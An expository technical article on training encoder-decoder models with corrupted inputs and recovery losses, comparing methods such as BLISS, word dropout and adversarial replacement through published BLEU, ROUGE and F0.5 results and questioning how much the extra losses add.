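# Denoising objectives on corrupted inputs and the robustness of encoder-decoder models

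## Encoder-decoder models, corrupted inputs and the question

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another. The encoder converts the input into vectors, and the decoder uses them to write the output one piece at a time. The best-known use is machine translation, but these models also summarise articles and correct grammar. They normally train on clean text. Researchers have also trained them on deliberately damaged text, for instance by replacing, dropping or shuffling words, hoping that the models would cope better with messy input. Some add a second training goal, a recovery loss, which rewards the model for reconstructing the original text. Does the recovery loss achieve anything that training on damaged text alone does not? This is hard to tell from published results, because researchers can easily introduce the damage and the recovery loss together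 and credit the loss with the effect of both.

### From tokens to a translation

Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, discuss the Chinese sentence "tamen bupa kunnan zuochu weiqi AI". Word for word, this is "they not-afraid difficulty make Go AI" (Go is the board game). Their system translated it as "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI."

A translation model first splits the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which holds common words whole and rare words in fragments. A lookup table then maps each token in the sequence x = (x_1, ..., x_s) to a vector, called its embedding. Most later studies use the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its layers do not represent word order by themselves, so the model adds to each token's embedding a second vector, the position embedding,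 which depends only on the token's position in the sequence.

The encoder is a stack of layers, and in each layer every position takes in a weighted mix of the information at the other positions. The encoder produces one vector per token, h_1 to h_s. By the top layer, the vector at "kunnan", the word for difficulty, reflects the whole sentence as well as that word. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2022) write the whole step as h = enc(x + pos_emb(x)) in *BLISS*, a method that trains such models with recovery losses.

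The decoder then writes the translation y = (y_1, ..., y_t) from left to right. At each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder vectors and the words so far, and the probability of the full translation is the product of the steps:

P(y|x) = P(y_1|x) · P(y_2|y_1, x) · ... · P(y_t|y_1, ..., y_(t−1), x)

Training minimises the supervised loss, −log P(y|x), over many pairs of a sentence x and a human translation y. The logarithm turns the product of word probabilities into a sum, so each word of the human translation adds its own penalty. If the model gives "difficulties" a probability of 0.9 at its position, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3. The loss has no term for the source sentence, so the encoder improves only to the extent that better encoder vectors make the human translation more probable.

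### A small error, and how to score the damage

Cheng and colleagues then replaced "bupa" with its synonym "buwei". The same system translated the new sentence as "They are not afraid to make Go AI", omitting any mention of difficulties. When they replaced one word with a synonym in every sentence of a test set, 69.74% of the translations changed. This figure probably overstates the harm, because a changed translation isn't necessarily worse.

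Small errors spread because every encoder vector draws on every token, and because the decoder builds on its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Misspellings also do damage before encoding, because the vocabulary usually lacks the misspelt form and the model has to break it into unfamiliar fragments. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that one English-French system produced 1.25 fragments per word on clean English and 2.71 after keyboard typos.

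The usual measure of the damage is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues presented in *BLEU* in 2002. It computes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in a human reference translation, takes the geometric mean of those four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. If the first translation above is the reference and the second is the output, and the full stop counts as a word, the shares are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6, with a geometric mean of 0.75. The output has 9 words and the reference has 11, so the mean is multiplied by a penalty of e^(1−11/9), or 0.80. The resulting BLEU is about 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, which is high for a sentence that has lost part of its meaning. Researchers compute the score over a whole test set, where such oddities partly even out, and a score is informative only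 when compared with another on the same test set. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, since Papineni and colleagues report a human translator who scored about 35 against four references and 26 against two.

Three other metrics recur. METEOR also compares a translation with a reference, but counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, based on single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L). F0.5, used for grammar correction, combines precision (the share of the system's edits that are right) with recall (the share of the needed edits that it makes) and gives precision more weight.

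Early tests found that noisy input could sharply reduce translation quality. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested a German-English system that scored 34.22 BLEU on clean text. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters reduced the score to 3.39. When real spelling mistakes, taken from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing, replaced about 40% of the words, the score was 10.68. A native speaker had no trouble with a scrambled sample that the translation systems could not handle. Both tests used much more noise than ordinary careless typing produces.

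The results are also old. Peters and Martins compared a conventional English-French system with NLLB, a multilingual encoder-decoder model of 3.3 billion parameters. On clean text the two score almost the same, 87.74 and 88.11 on COMET, a metric that uses a neural network to score translations. By their linear estimate, swapping letters in every word lowers the conventional system's score by 71 points, NLLB's by 22 and GPT-3.5's by under 5. None of the open models they tested had any training designed for robustness. Most experiments on recovery losses used small models trained from scratch, so they address a weakness that larger models and training sets have since reduced by other means.

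### Three measurements that share a name

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness in general terms as the performance of a model trained on examples from a distribution D when it is tested on examples from a different distribution D′. Whether a recovery loss improves robustness depends heavily on D′.

D′ can be the same sort of text with errors in it, as in the letter-swap tests, or clean text about something else, which is domain shift. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German-English model on medical text only. It scored 61.5 BLEU on medical sentences and an average of 11.7 on software manuals, legal text, subtitles and the Koran. Given an error-free German line meaning "But be subtle about it", the model produced a fluent English sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients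 with renal impairment. The other four test sets were harder, but that explains only part of the drop, since a model with training data from all the domains averaged 35.4 on them.

A model trained to handle noise may not handle domain shift. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial typos recovered 20% to 50% of the BLEU lost to real misspellings. The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a test set of Reddit posts that many papers use as a robustness benchmark, likely because MTNT contains few misspellings. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of its English words are misspelled. They also point out that no cleaned version of the posts exists, so nobody can separate the effects of the errors from those of the unfamiliar style.

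Many papers also present better scores on the ordinary clean test set as evidence of robustness. Here D′ is the same as D, and the improvement is in generalisation. The main results of Zhang and colleagues, whose title includes the word "robust", are gains of 0.6 to 0.8 BLEU over a plain Transformer on three clean translation test sets. Only their separate tests, with 2% to 16% of the input shuffled or replaced, measure robustness to noise.

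The distinction also matters for noisy scores, because a generally better model tends to score higher on every test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two image classifiers. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted test but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. The paper proposes measuring "effective robustness", the accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy predicted from the model's standard score. Fitting that prediction takes a large collection of ordinary models, which translation researchers seldom have. They need at least to report clean and noisy scores side by side. If a recovery loss adds one point to both, it has improved translation in general without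 reducing the drop caused by noise.

### Where recovery losses come from

A recovery loss is a form of self-supervision. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-supervision" for tasks in which a network uses one part of its input to predict either another part or a label that a program can derive from the input. No person has to write the answers. For a corrupted sentence, the answer is the original sentence.

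Denoising objectives are older than the Transformer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into an internal vector and then rebuilds the input from it. If the internal vector is large enough, the network can just copy the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, prevented this by setting a random fraction of the input values to zero, feeding the damaged version to the network, and scoring the output against the undamaged original. To fill the gaps, the network has to use regularities among the remaining values. They credit work from 1987 with using autoencoders to remove noise, but their own aim was to learn good internal representations, which they then used as the starting point for a classifier.

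About a decade later, masked language models such as BERT applied the same principle to text. They replace some of the tokens in a sentence with a special symbol and learn to predict the original tokens from the rest. They do this on large amounts of unlabelled text before any training on a task. Zhang and colleagues name these models as their inspiration and make two changes. Their model learns to restore corrupted tokens while it learns the task, using the same labelled pairs for both, and it predicts the tokens' original positions as well as their identities.

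The first change makes the results harder to interpret than they were for Vincent and colleagues. Their supervised phase used unmodified data, so corruption entered only through the reconstruction task. When both losses are computed on the same corrupted sentence, the corruption can help through either loss.

### Three ways to train

If we replace "kunnan" (difficulty) in the earlier Chinese sentence with a random word, say "pingguo" (apple), we get a corrupted sentence x̃. We can then compare three training regimes.

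| Regime | Input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean supervised training | x | −log P(y\|x) |
| Corruption alone | x̃ | −log P(y\|x̃) |
| Corruption plus a recovery loss | x̃ | −log P(y\|x̃) + λ · L_recovery |

In general form the last regime minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_recovery

where L_task is the supervised loss on the corrupted input and λ is a number that sets the weight of the extra goal. L_recovery takes several forms. For token recovery, predicting the original token at a position from the encoder's vector there, it is −Σ log P(x_i|h̃_i), where h̃_i is the encoder vector at position i of the corrupted sentence. In the example this rewards the model for predicting "kunnan" from the vector at "pingguo". Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for each of their two recovery losses.

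Corrupting the input already makes the translation task demanding. The Chinese word for "difficulties" is missing from the input, but the human translation still contains "difficulties", so the model has to learn to predict the English word from context. The ordinary loss therefore also trains a kind of reconstruction, in the target language and through the decoder. The recovery loss adds a more direct signal at the encoder, and its value is whatever that signal contributes beyond corruption alone.

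Comparing models trained on corrupted inputs with and without the recovery loss measures that loss's contribution, provided the kind and amount of corruption stay the same. Setting λ to zero in the formula removes the recovery loss and changes nothing else. A comparison with clean training changes both the data and the loss. *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness* (2021) covers all three regimes and evaluates them with METEOR. Models trained on noisy text improved further when they also learned to correct the errors, and their advantage widened as the noise increased.

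Zhang and colleagues come close to such a comparison in one place. On a standard English-German test, a plain Transformer scored 26.7 BLEU. It scored 26.9 with SwitchOut, an existing method that replaces random words, and 27.1 when they combined SwitchOut-style corruption with their recovery losses. On these numbers, the recovery losses account for half of the 0.4-point gain. For their own mix of shuffling and replacement, they removed the token loss and the position loss one at a time but never together, so they report no result for that corruption alone.

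*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) compared BLEU differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. Averaged over all pairs, a difference of 0.27 predicted the human preference no better than chance, while agreement was 65% at 1.06 and 80% at 2.34, and never reached 90%. When one system was an improved version of the other, a 2-point gain agreed with the judges about 90% of the time, against roughly 55% for unrelated systems. Two models that differ only in a recovery loss are closely related, so BLEU is at its most reliable here, but a gain of a few tenths of a point, such as 0.2, on one test set is still weak evidence of better translation.

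Testing for significance makes BLEU comparisons somewhat more reliable. In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), BLEU rankings matched human judgments on 74.6% of system pairs, and on 83.4% once the researchers excluded pairs whose scores did not differ significantly. However, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found many pairs with very large metric differences but no significant difference in human judgments. Similar results across tasks partly make up for this uncertainty. With SwitchOut-style corruption, the recovery losses of Zhang and colleagues also added 0.6 points of F0.5 in grammar correction and 0.2 of ROUGE-L in summarisation. These gains are small too, but they are all in the same direction.

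## Training on corrupted inputs without a recovery loss

A recovery loss is worth adding only if it works better than training on corrupted inputs alone. If researchers train the control, which has no recovery loss, on a poor kind of noise or too much of it, they can easily show that the extra loss helps.

### Damaging a sentence

Suppose a model has to translate "The old bridge closed after the heavy rain" into German. A program can corrupt the English sentence in several ways and leave the German translation unchanged.

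| Corruption | Damaged input |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | The old bridge closed piano the heavy rain |
| Dropping | The old closed after the heavy rain |
| Placeholder | The old ▢ closed after the heavy rain |
| Shuffling within a window | The bridge old closed the after heavy rain |
| Character edits | The old brdge closed afetr the heqavy rain |
| Real typing errors | The old brige closed after the hevy rain |
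| Adversarial replacement | The old bridge opened after the heavy rain |

Random replacement swaps each word, with a fixed probability, for another word from the vocabulary. If all words are equally likely to be chosen, most replacements make no sense in context, such as "piano" for "closed". Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, also tested a version that favors similar words. It takes the dot product of the original word's embedding with every embedding in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities, so "closed" is more likely to become a word like "shut".

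Dropping a word can mean deleting it or, as in Takase and Kiyono's word dropout, keeping its position and setting its embedding to zero. Using a placeholder is nearly the same as zeroing, except that the placeholder symbol has its own embedding. Zeroing and placeholders both show where a word is missing. A random replacement doesn't show which word changed, so the model also has to detect which words are unreliable. Shuffling within a window keeps every word but loses some of the order. In the example, the program shuffles words in groups of three, so no word moves more than two places.

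Character edits delete, insert, substitute or swap single letters. Belinkov and Bisk also used keyboard typos, which replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("bridge" becomes "brisge"), and scrambled all the letters in every word ("gdiber"). For real errors, they built look-up tables of words and their recorded misspellings. The French table covers 65,156 words and the German one only 1,344, with two or three misspellings per word on average.

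Adversarial replacement uses the translation model's gradients to find a word likely to make the translation worse. The word chosen depends on the model, so "opened" in the table is only an illustration.

### How much noise, and where

The most obvious setting is the rate, the share of words that the program damages. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) varied it for adversarial replacements in Chinese-English translation. The model scored 45.08 BLEU on the validation set without replacements and 45.23 with 25% of the source words replaced, but 44.25 at 50% and 44.18 at 75%. Such a limit is expected because, once most of the content words are gone, the input no longer determines the translation and the loss rewards guessing.

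Studies also differ in how much clean text they keep. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin and colleagues left each word intact with a probability of 60% and applied each of the four character edits with a probability of 10%. At these rates, our eight-word sentence would stay clean about 1.7% of the time (0.6 to the power of 8). They drew new errors each time a sentence came up in training. Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy of the training set, damaged every word that the noise type could apply to, and kept no clean sentences. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey trained on both the clean and the damaged version of every sentence. Takase and Kiyono started with almost no replacements and raised the rate to 10%, which by their formula takes about 4,700 of the 50,000 training steps.

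A program can also corrupt the decoder's input, which during training is the earlier words of the human translation. Much of the benefit that papers report for corruption comes from the decoder side, which matters when comparing corruption with recovery losses, because those losses restore the source sentence.

### Cheap noise against adversarial noise

Takase and Kiyono asked whether adversarial noise is worth its price. They trained Transformers of two sizes on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and averaged BLEU over seven yearly news test sets. Their adversarial method does not replace words. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to a word's embedding, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and adds a short vector in that direction:

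r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where ε fixes the length of the step. This needs an additional pass forwards and backwards through the network. The method also includes a matching loss, which pushes the model's outputs for clean and damaged inputs together, so it gets more help than corruption alone.

Corruption barely changed the smaller model's average score. The average was 26.59 without corruption and 26.72 with the adversarial method, which trained at 44% of the speed. The faster methods fell in between, except for uniform replacement on the encoder side only, which lowered the average slightly to 26.38. The larger model benefited more. The table gives its results on clean text and on the same text with 10% of the source words replaced by random ones.

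| Training of the larger model | Clean BLEU | BLEU with 10% replaced | Drop | Relative training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 26.88 | 17.80 | 9.08 | 1.00 |
| Uniform replacement | 27.57 | 18.93 | 8.64 | 1.00 |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 18.56 | 8.96 | 1.00 |
| Similar-word replacement | 27.37 | 23.13 | 4.24 | 0.92 |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | 27.57 | 23.58 | 3.99 | 0.92 |
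| Adversarial | 27.34 | 18.08 | 9.26 | 0.33 |

On clean text, the faster methods did at least as well as the adversarial one in about a third of the time. Takase and Kiyono estimate that one adversarial run of this model costs roughly $1,800 on rented hardware. In the table, the faster methods corrupt both the encoder's and the decoder's input. With uniform replacement on the encoder's input only, the clean average was 27.27, so corrupting that input alone accounts for 0.39 of the 0.69-point gain.

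Surprisingly, the model trained with uniform replacement, the same noise used in the test, had almost as large a drop in score as the model trained on uncorrupted inputs. Similar-word replacement more than halved the drop, so most of it was avoidable. Takase and Kiyono don't explain the difference. They count the adversarial model as more robust because it scored above the model trained on uncorrupted inputs at every noise level. But its drop at the 10% level was slightly larger, so it was a better translator in general and no more robust to this noise.

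The pattern on clean text held with more data. With 20 million machine-translated pairs added, a still larger model scored 29.02 without corruption, 29.78 with word dropout and 29.43 with adversarial noise. With only 160,000 German-English pairs, the adversarial method scored highest, at 36.09, against 35.64 for word dropout and 35.22 for no corruption. When trained for twice as many steps, which took about as long as adversarial training, word dropout reached 36.06 and its combinations with replacement reached about 36.2. The model without corruption was not trained for twice as many steps, so some of this improvement may just come from longer training. In grammar correction, word dropout raised F0.5 from 64.74 to 65.47, and adding similar-word replacement raised it to 65.97, close to the adversarial method's 65.90. Zhang and colleagues report gains on these two tasks from adding recovery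 losses to word replacement, but noise that takes little compute often achieves gains at least as large without those losses.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey report much larger gains from adversarial inputs, which their program makes by damaging source sentences. On clean tests, scores rose by 2.8 BLEU for Chinese-English and 1.6 for English-German.

1. It runs the clean sentence through the translation model and computes the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to each word's embedding.
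2. It picks a share of the positions at random, usually 25%.
3. At each of these positions, a language model that reads the context on both sides proposes the ten most probable words, and the program removes the original word from the list.
4. It chooses the candidate x whose embedding differs from the original word's in the direction closest to the gradient, that is, the x with the highest cosine similarity between e(x) − e(x_i) and g_i.

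The program uses the language model to keep the replacements plausible and the gradient to make them harmful. It then corrupts the decoder's input in a similar way, mostly at the words that the translation model links to the changed source words. The translation model still has to produce the original translation. The whole procedure adds at most 20% to the training time, far less than the adversarial method in the other study adds.

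The figure of 2.8 is the gain on the best of the Chinese-English sets. The average over all six, including the validation set, is 2.25. On English-German, 1.6 is the gain for the larger model, and the smaller one improved by 1.0. An ablation on the Chinese-English validation set shows where the improvement comes from:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 44.59 |
| + language-model losses | 45.08 |
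| + language-model losses, damaged source | 45.23 |
| + language-model losses, damaged decoder input | 46.26 |
| + damaged source and decoder input | 46.61 |
| + all three | 46.95 |

Damaging only the source adds 0.15 points, and damaging only the decoder's input adds 1.18. Damaging the source helps more when the decoder's input is also damaged, adding 0.69 points. The full system also continues to train its language models to predict words from context during translation training. These models share word embeddings with the translation model, so their losses resemble a recovery loss. Removing those losses lowers the score by 0.34 points, but corruption alone still adds 2.02, mostly from damaging the decoder's input.

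It is less clear that the replacements need to be adversarial. On the same validation set, word dropout on the source side scored 44.96, adversarial changes to the embeddings scored 45.11, and SwitchOut, applied to both sides, scored 45.47. The first two scores fit Takase and Kiyono's finding that adversarial changes to embeddings hardly beat word dropout. Neither study replaced the same number of words on both sides with random choices from the language model's list, a comparison that would show what the gradient contributes.

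Cheng and colleagues tested their model and a plain Transformer on input in which 15% of the words had been replaced with related ones. The Transformer's score fell by 8.9 points to 35.71, and their model's fell by 7.1 to 39.89. More than half of their model's 4.2-point lead on this input was already there on clean text.

### From one kind of noise to another

All these tests used word replacement in both training and the noisy test. Belinkov and Bisk trained a German-English model on one kind of character noise at a time and tested it on all the others. The model builds each word's vector from its letters, so a misspelt word does not automatically become an unknown one. The table shows BLEU scores, with training noise in rows and test noise in columns.

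| Training | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Real errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Scramble and keyboard | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
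| Scramble, keyboard and real errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on noise worked extremely well for the kinds of noise in the training data but hardly helped with other kinds. The main exception was training on full scrambles, which also worked on swaps, a mild form of scrambling. But training on scrambles halved the score on keyboard typos. A model trained on a mix of several kinds of noise handled all of them, but scored three or four points lower on clean text.

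Training on artificial noise of any kind barely helped the model handle real errors. Training on real errors helped much more, but the test errors came from the same table of misspellings. The table had 1,344 words with about 2.5 misspellings each, so the model could learn most of them as extra vocabulary. This model also scored nine points lower on clean text. The program that added the errors misspelt every word in the table, so the model never saw those words spelt correctly in training, which probably explains much of the drop.

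Karpukhin and colleagues used the same translation data and real errors from the same sources, but reached the opposite conclusion. With errors in 39% of the German words, their mix of artificial edits raised BLEU from 12.49 to 23.34. The gain was 7.95 points in French and 2.27 in Czech. On clean text, the scores changed by less than a point (−0.67, +0.33 and −0.39).

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Belinkov and Bisk did not train on deletions or insertions, which Karpukhin and colleagues found to be the most useful edits. In German, training on deletions alone added 4.90 BLEU, insertions 2.51 and swaps 1.55, while substitutions lowered the score by 0.50. Removing deletions from the full mix lowered the score by 8.38, compared with only 0.27 for swaps. The gain from swaps alone is about the same as the best gain that Belinkov and Bisk got from artificial noise,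 1.57 points. They also manually checked about 40 of the German errors and found that 32% were missing letters and 34% were misspellings based on sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", many of which also drop or add a letter. So training on artificial noise can help with real errors, provided that the noise resembles them. The studies also differ in other ways, including the architecture and the amount of clean text, and the runs with a single edit type had less total noise than the full mix.

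The large gains also came on very noisy text. When only 2.4% of the German words contained an error, noise training raised BLEU by 0.22, and when 1.6% of the Czech words did, it lowered BLEU by 0.12. In 2024, Peters and Martins still called it an open question whether artificial noise helps with natural errors.

A milder corruption keeps the spelling and changes only how the model splits words into fragments, for example "br-idge" in one sentence and "bri-dge" in another. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this on English-German. With 10% of the words misspelt, the ordinary model kept 74% of its clean BLEU score and the model trained with random splits kept 84%, although neither had trained on added misspellings. Both scored about 39.7 on clean text. The same technique brought no consistent gain on real user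 posts. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) found that training on noise that imitates such posts more closely recovers part of the lost quality. Training on real examples can help more. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (Li and Specia, 2019) reported a gain of over five BLEU points on French Reddit posts from 19,000 translated ones, though some of that gain comes from learning the style of the posts.

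### Noise training on pretrained models

Recent studies start from pretrained language models. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instructions. They damaged between 0% and 100% of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. When every test instruction was damaged too, the models trained on fully damaged instructions beat those trained on clean ones by 0.1 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 0 to 3.2 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The model with the largest gain, Qwen-2.5 7B, scored 50.6 after clean fine-tuning and 53.8 after noisy fine-tuning, but it had scored 54.9 before any fine-tuning, so the noise mainly reduced the drop caused by fine-tuning.

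One of these models even did slightly better on clean tests after training on instructions with all the words shuffled. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that it could infer the task from the accompanying input, which they left intact. A translation model has no second source of information, so it is likely to tolerate less noise.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) also finds uneven benefits from further training several language models on noisy text. It measures how far the models' output probabilities on noisy input differ from those on clean input. At a noise level of 0.1, the average distance fell from 0.30 to 0.17 for character noise, but for word noise it started at 0.17 and barely changed.

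The closest recent work to the older translation experiments is by Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*. They fine-tuned only the encoder of four pretrained translation models, either on clean sentences or on sentences with one wrong article, preposition or noun number. The clean version serves as a control, because fine-tuning also adapts a model to the subject matter. For the model M2M100, a wrong preposition lowered the English-Spanish COMET score by 1.36 points before fine-tuning, by 1.00 after clean fine-tuning and by 0.28 after noisy fine-tuning. The noisy version also scored slightly higher on clean text, at 77.51 against 77.14. However, the training and test errors were of the same type, which is again the easy case, and noisy fine-tuning could recover only about a point.

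Issam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a word's vector in the encoder whether the word was wrong. The classifiers improved over roughly the first half of the layers, then levelled off, and in the models with noisy fine-tuning they got worse. Meanwhile, the vectors of the wrong words generally moved closer to those of the correct words. This suggests that encoders learn some repair from the translation loss, without a loss for recovering the original tokens. It does not prove that the encoder repairs each word, because the distance measure compares whole sets of vectors.

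## Predicting the original tokens and positions from the encoder

The encoders that Issam and colleagues examined learned to repair corrupted input to some extent when trained on the translation loss alone. BLISS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the encoder to do this directly. A program corrupts some of the source sentences, and two classifiers use the encoder's vectors to predict the clean sentence's tokens and their positions. The decoder has to produce the correct translation from the same vectors.

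### How BLISS damages a sentence

The program first shuffles tokens within a short window and then replaces tokens with random ones from the source vocabulary. For each operation, it randomly selects a share γ of the training sentences, 30% or 40% depending on the task. If the two selections are independent, a γ of 30% leaves 49% of the sentences clean and applies both operations to 9%.

The program may change at most αL tokens in a sentence of L tokens, with α between 0.08 and 0.15. If it always changed the maximum, the model would see only one degree of damage. It therefore draws the number of tokens, l, from a geometric distribution that stops at the cap:

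P(l) = p(1 − p)^(l−1) / Σ p(1 − p)^(i−1), with the sum running from i = 1 to αL

An ordinary geometric distribution describes how many times you toss a coin to get the first head, if heads has probability p. In BLISS, p is 0.2, so each number of changes is 0.8 times as likely as the number below it. The denominator rescales the probabilities so that those up to the cap add up to 1.

With a cap of 10%, a sentence of 20 tokens can have one or two changes. The unscaled probabilities are 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which sum to 0.36. Dividing by 0.36 gives a probability of 0.56 for one change and 0.44 for two. A sentence of 50 tokens can have up to five changes, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12, so the rule favours fewer changes only mildly.

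Even so, the corruption is light. The program selects only 30% of sentences and makes 1.44 replacements on average in a selected 20-token sentence, so it replaces about 2% of all source tokens. Takase and Kiyono raised their replacement rate to 10%.

The shuffling may be even lighter. In their noise tests, Zhang and colleagues choose a span of a given length and shuffle the words inside it. If the training program works the same way, a one-token span stays as it is, and a random reordering of two tokens leaves them in their original order half the time. Only about 7% of 20-token sentences would then have any token out of place. The paper doesn't make this clear, but it matters for position prediction because the model can learn little from predicting positions in a sentence that is still in its original order.

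### Two classifiers

The encoder produces a vector h̃_i of 512 numbers at each position i of the damaged sentence. The token classifier multiplies this vector by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. For English-German, with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the matrix has about 16.8 million parameters. The position classifier does the same with 400 columns, one for each possible position, and needs only about 205,000 parameters. Translation doesn't use either classifier, so both can be discarded after training and add no time to translation.

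BLISS then minimises the sum of three terms:

L = −log P(y|x̃) − 0.005 · Σ log P(x_i|h̃_i) − 0.005 · Σ log P(p_i|h̃_i)

The first term is the translation loss on the damaged sentence x̃. The second is token recovery, where x_i is the original token. The third is position prediction, where p_i is the token's position before the shuffle. With weights of 0.005, 200 source tokens predicted with a given probability add as much to the loss as one word of the translation predicted with that probability.

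Suppose the program turns "The old bridge closed after the heavy rain" into "The bridge old closed after the heavy rain". "Closed" is still the fourth word, so the correct answer for it is 4. The encoder's input there is the embedding of "closed" plus the position embedding for 4. Residual connections add each Transformer layer's result to its input instead of overwriting it, so the position embedding can pass through to the top layer, where the classifier only has to identify it.

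"Bridge" is now second, so its position embedding no longer matches its original position. To predict that position, 3, the encoder has to work out from the other words that "old" belongs before "bridge". This can teach it about word order, whereas predicting the position of "closed", which hasn't moved, requires little more than copying. A randomly replaced word that hasn't moved is just as easy to place, so what the encoder learns from this loss depends almost entirely on the shuffling.

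*Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information* (2020) shows that the original tokens and positions are easy to predict when the tokens have not been moved. The study trained a linear classifier on the outputs of frozen encoders from ordinary multilingual translation models, which had been trained without a recovery loss. On three datasets, the classifier identified the input token at a position 99.5% to 99.9% of the time and the position 85% to 93% of the time. Removing the residual connections from one middle layer and retraining the models lowered token accuracy to between 49% and 72% and position accuracy to between 23% and 51%, so the residual connections carry much of this information.

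Both of BLISS's extra tasks are nearly solved for undamaged tokens before training on them starts. The paper describes restoring the damaged tokens, but its formulas sum over every token in the sentence. The difference is probably small, because a token the classifier already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to the loss.

The formula is also ambiguous about the token target after a shuffle. Taken literally, it pairs the vector at position 2 with the second token of the clean sentence, "old". But the position target for that vector has to be 3, the original position of "bridge", or the position task would be trivial everywhere. The same vector would then have to predict the identity of "old" and the original position of "bridge". If the token target instead moves with the word, recovering shuffled tokens is trivial, and the model learns from token recovery only where tokens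 were replaced.

More position information in the encoder can make translation worse. Removing the residual connections in *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information* raised the average score on one dataset from 10.8 to 17.7 BLEU for zero-shot translation, which is translation between languages that were never paired in training. Scores for the language pairs seen in training fell by 0.4 points. *TPDM* (Chen, Zhang and Fu, 2023) found that a classifier became worse at reading positions from a multilingual model's encoder as training went on, but became better when the model had no position embeddings. Translation training seems to lead to an intermediate amount of position information, and a loss that rewards position prediction at every token could push the encoder past that amount. This is less of a concern for BLISS, which translates one language pair at a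 time and gives the loss a tiny weight.

### BLISS against corruption alone

Zhang and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on five datasets. Three are for translation, with 160,000 sentence pairs for German-English, 610,000 for English-Romanian and 4.5 million for English-German. The other two are for grammar correction, with 1.3 million pairs, and summarising news articles, with about 300,000.

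The baselines for BLISS are five methods that have no recovery loss. Dropout removes 10% of the tokens, Blank replaces 10% with a placeholder, and Shuffle reorders words within a window of three. SeqMix blends pairs of training examples on both the source and target sides, and SwitchOut replaces words at random on both sides. The table gives BLEU for translation, F0.5 for grammar correction and ROUGE-L for summarisation.

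| Method | German-English | English-Romanian | English-German | Grammar correction | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 35.1 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 51.2 | 36.8 |
| Dropout | 35.4 | 35.2 | 26.5 | 52.6 | 37.1 |
| Blank | 35.6 | 35.4 | 27.0 | 51.0 | 36.8 |
| Shuffle | 34.9 | 34.4 | 26.5 | 47.3 | 36.8 |
| SeqMix | 35.4 | 35.5 | 26.8 | 50.8 | 36.9 |
| SwitchOut | 35.6 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 52.3 | 37.1 |
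| BLISS | 35.7 | 35.5 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 37.3 |

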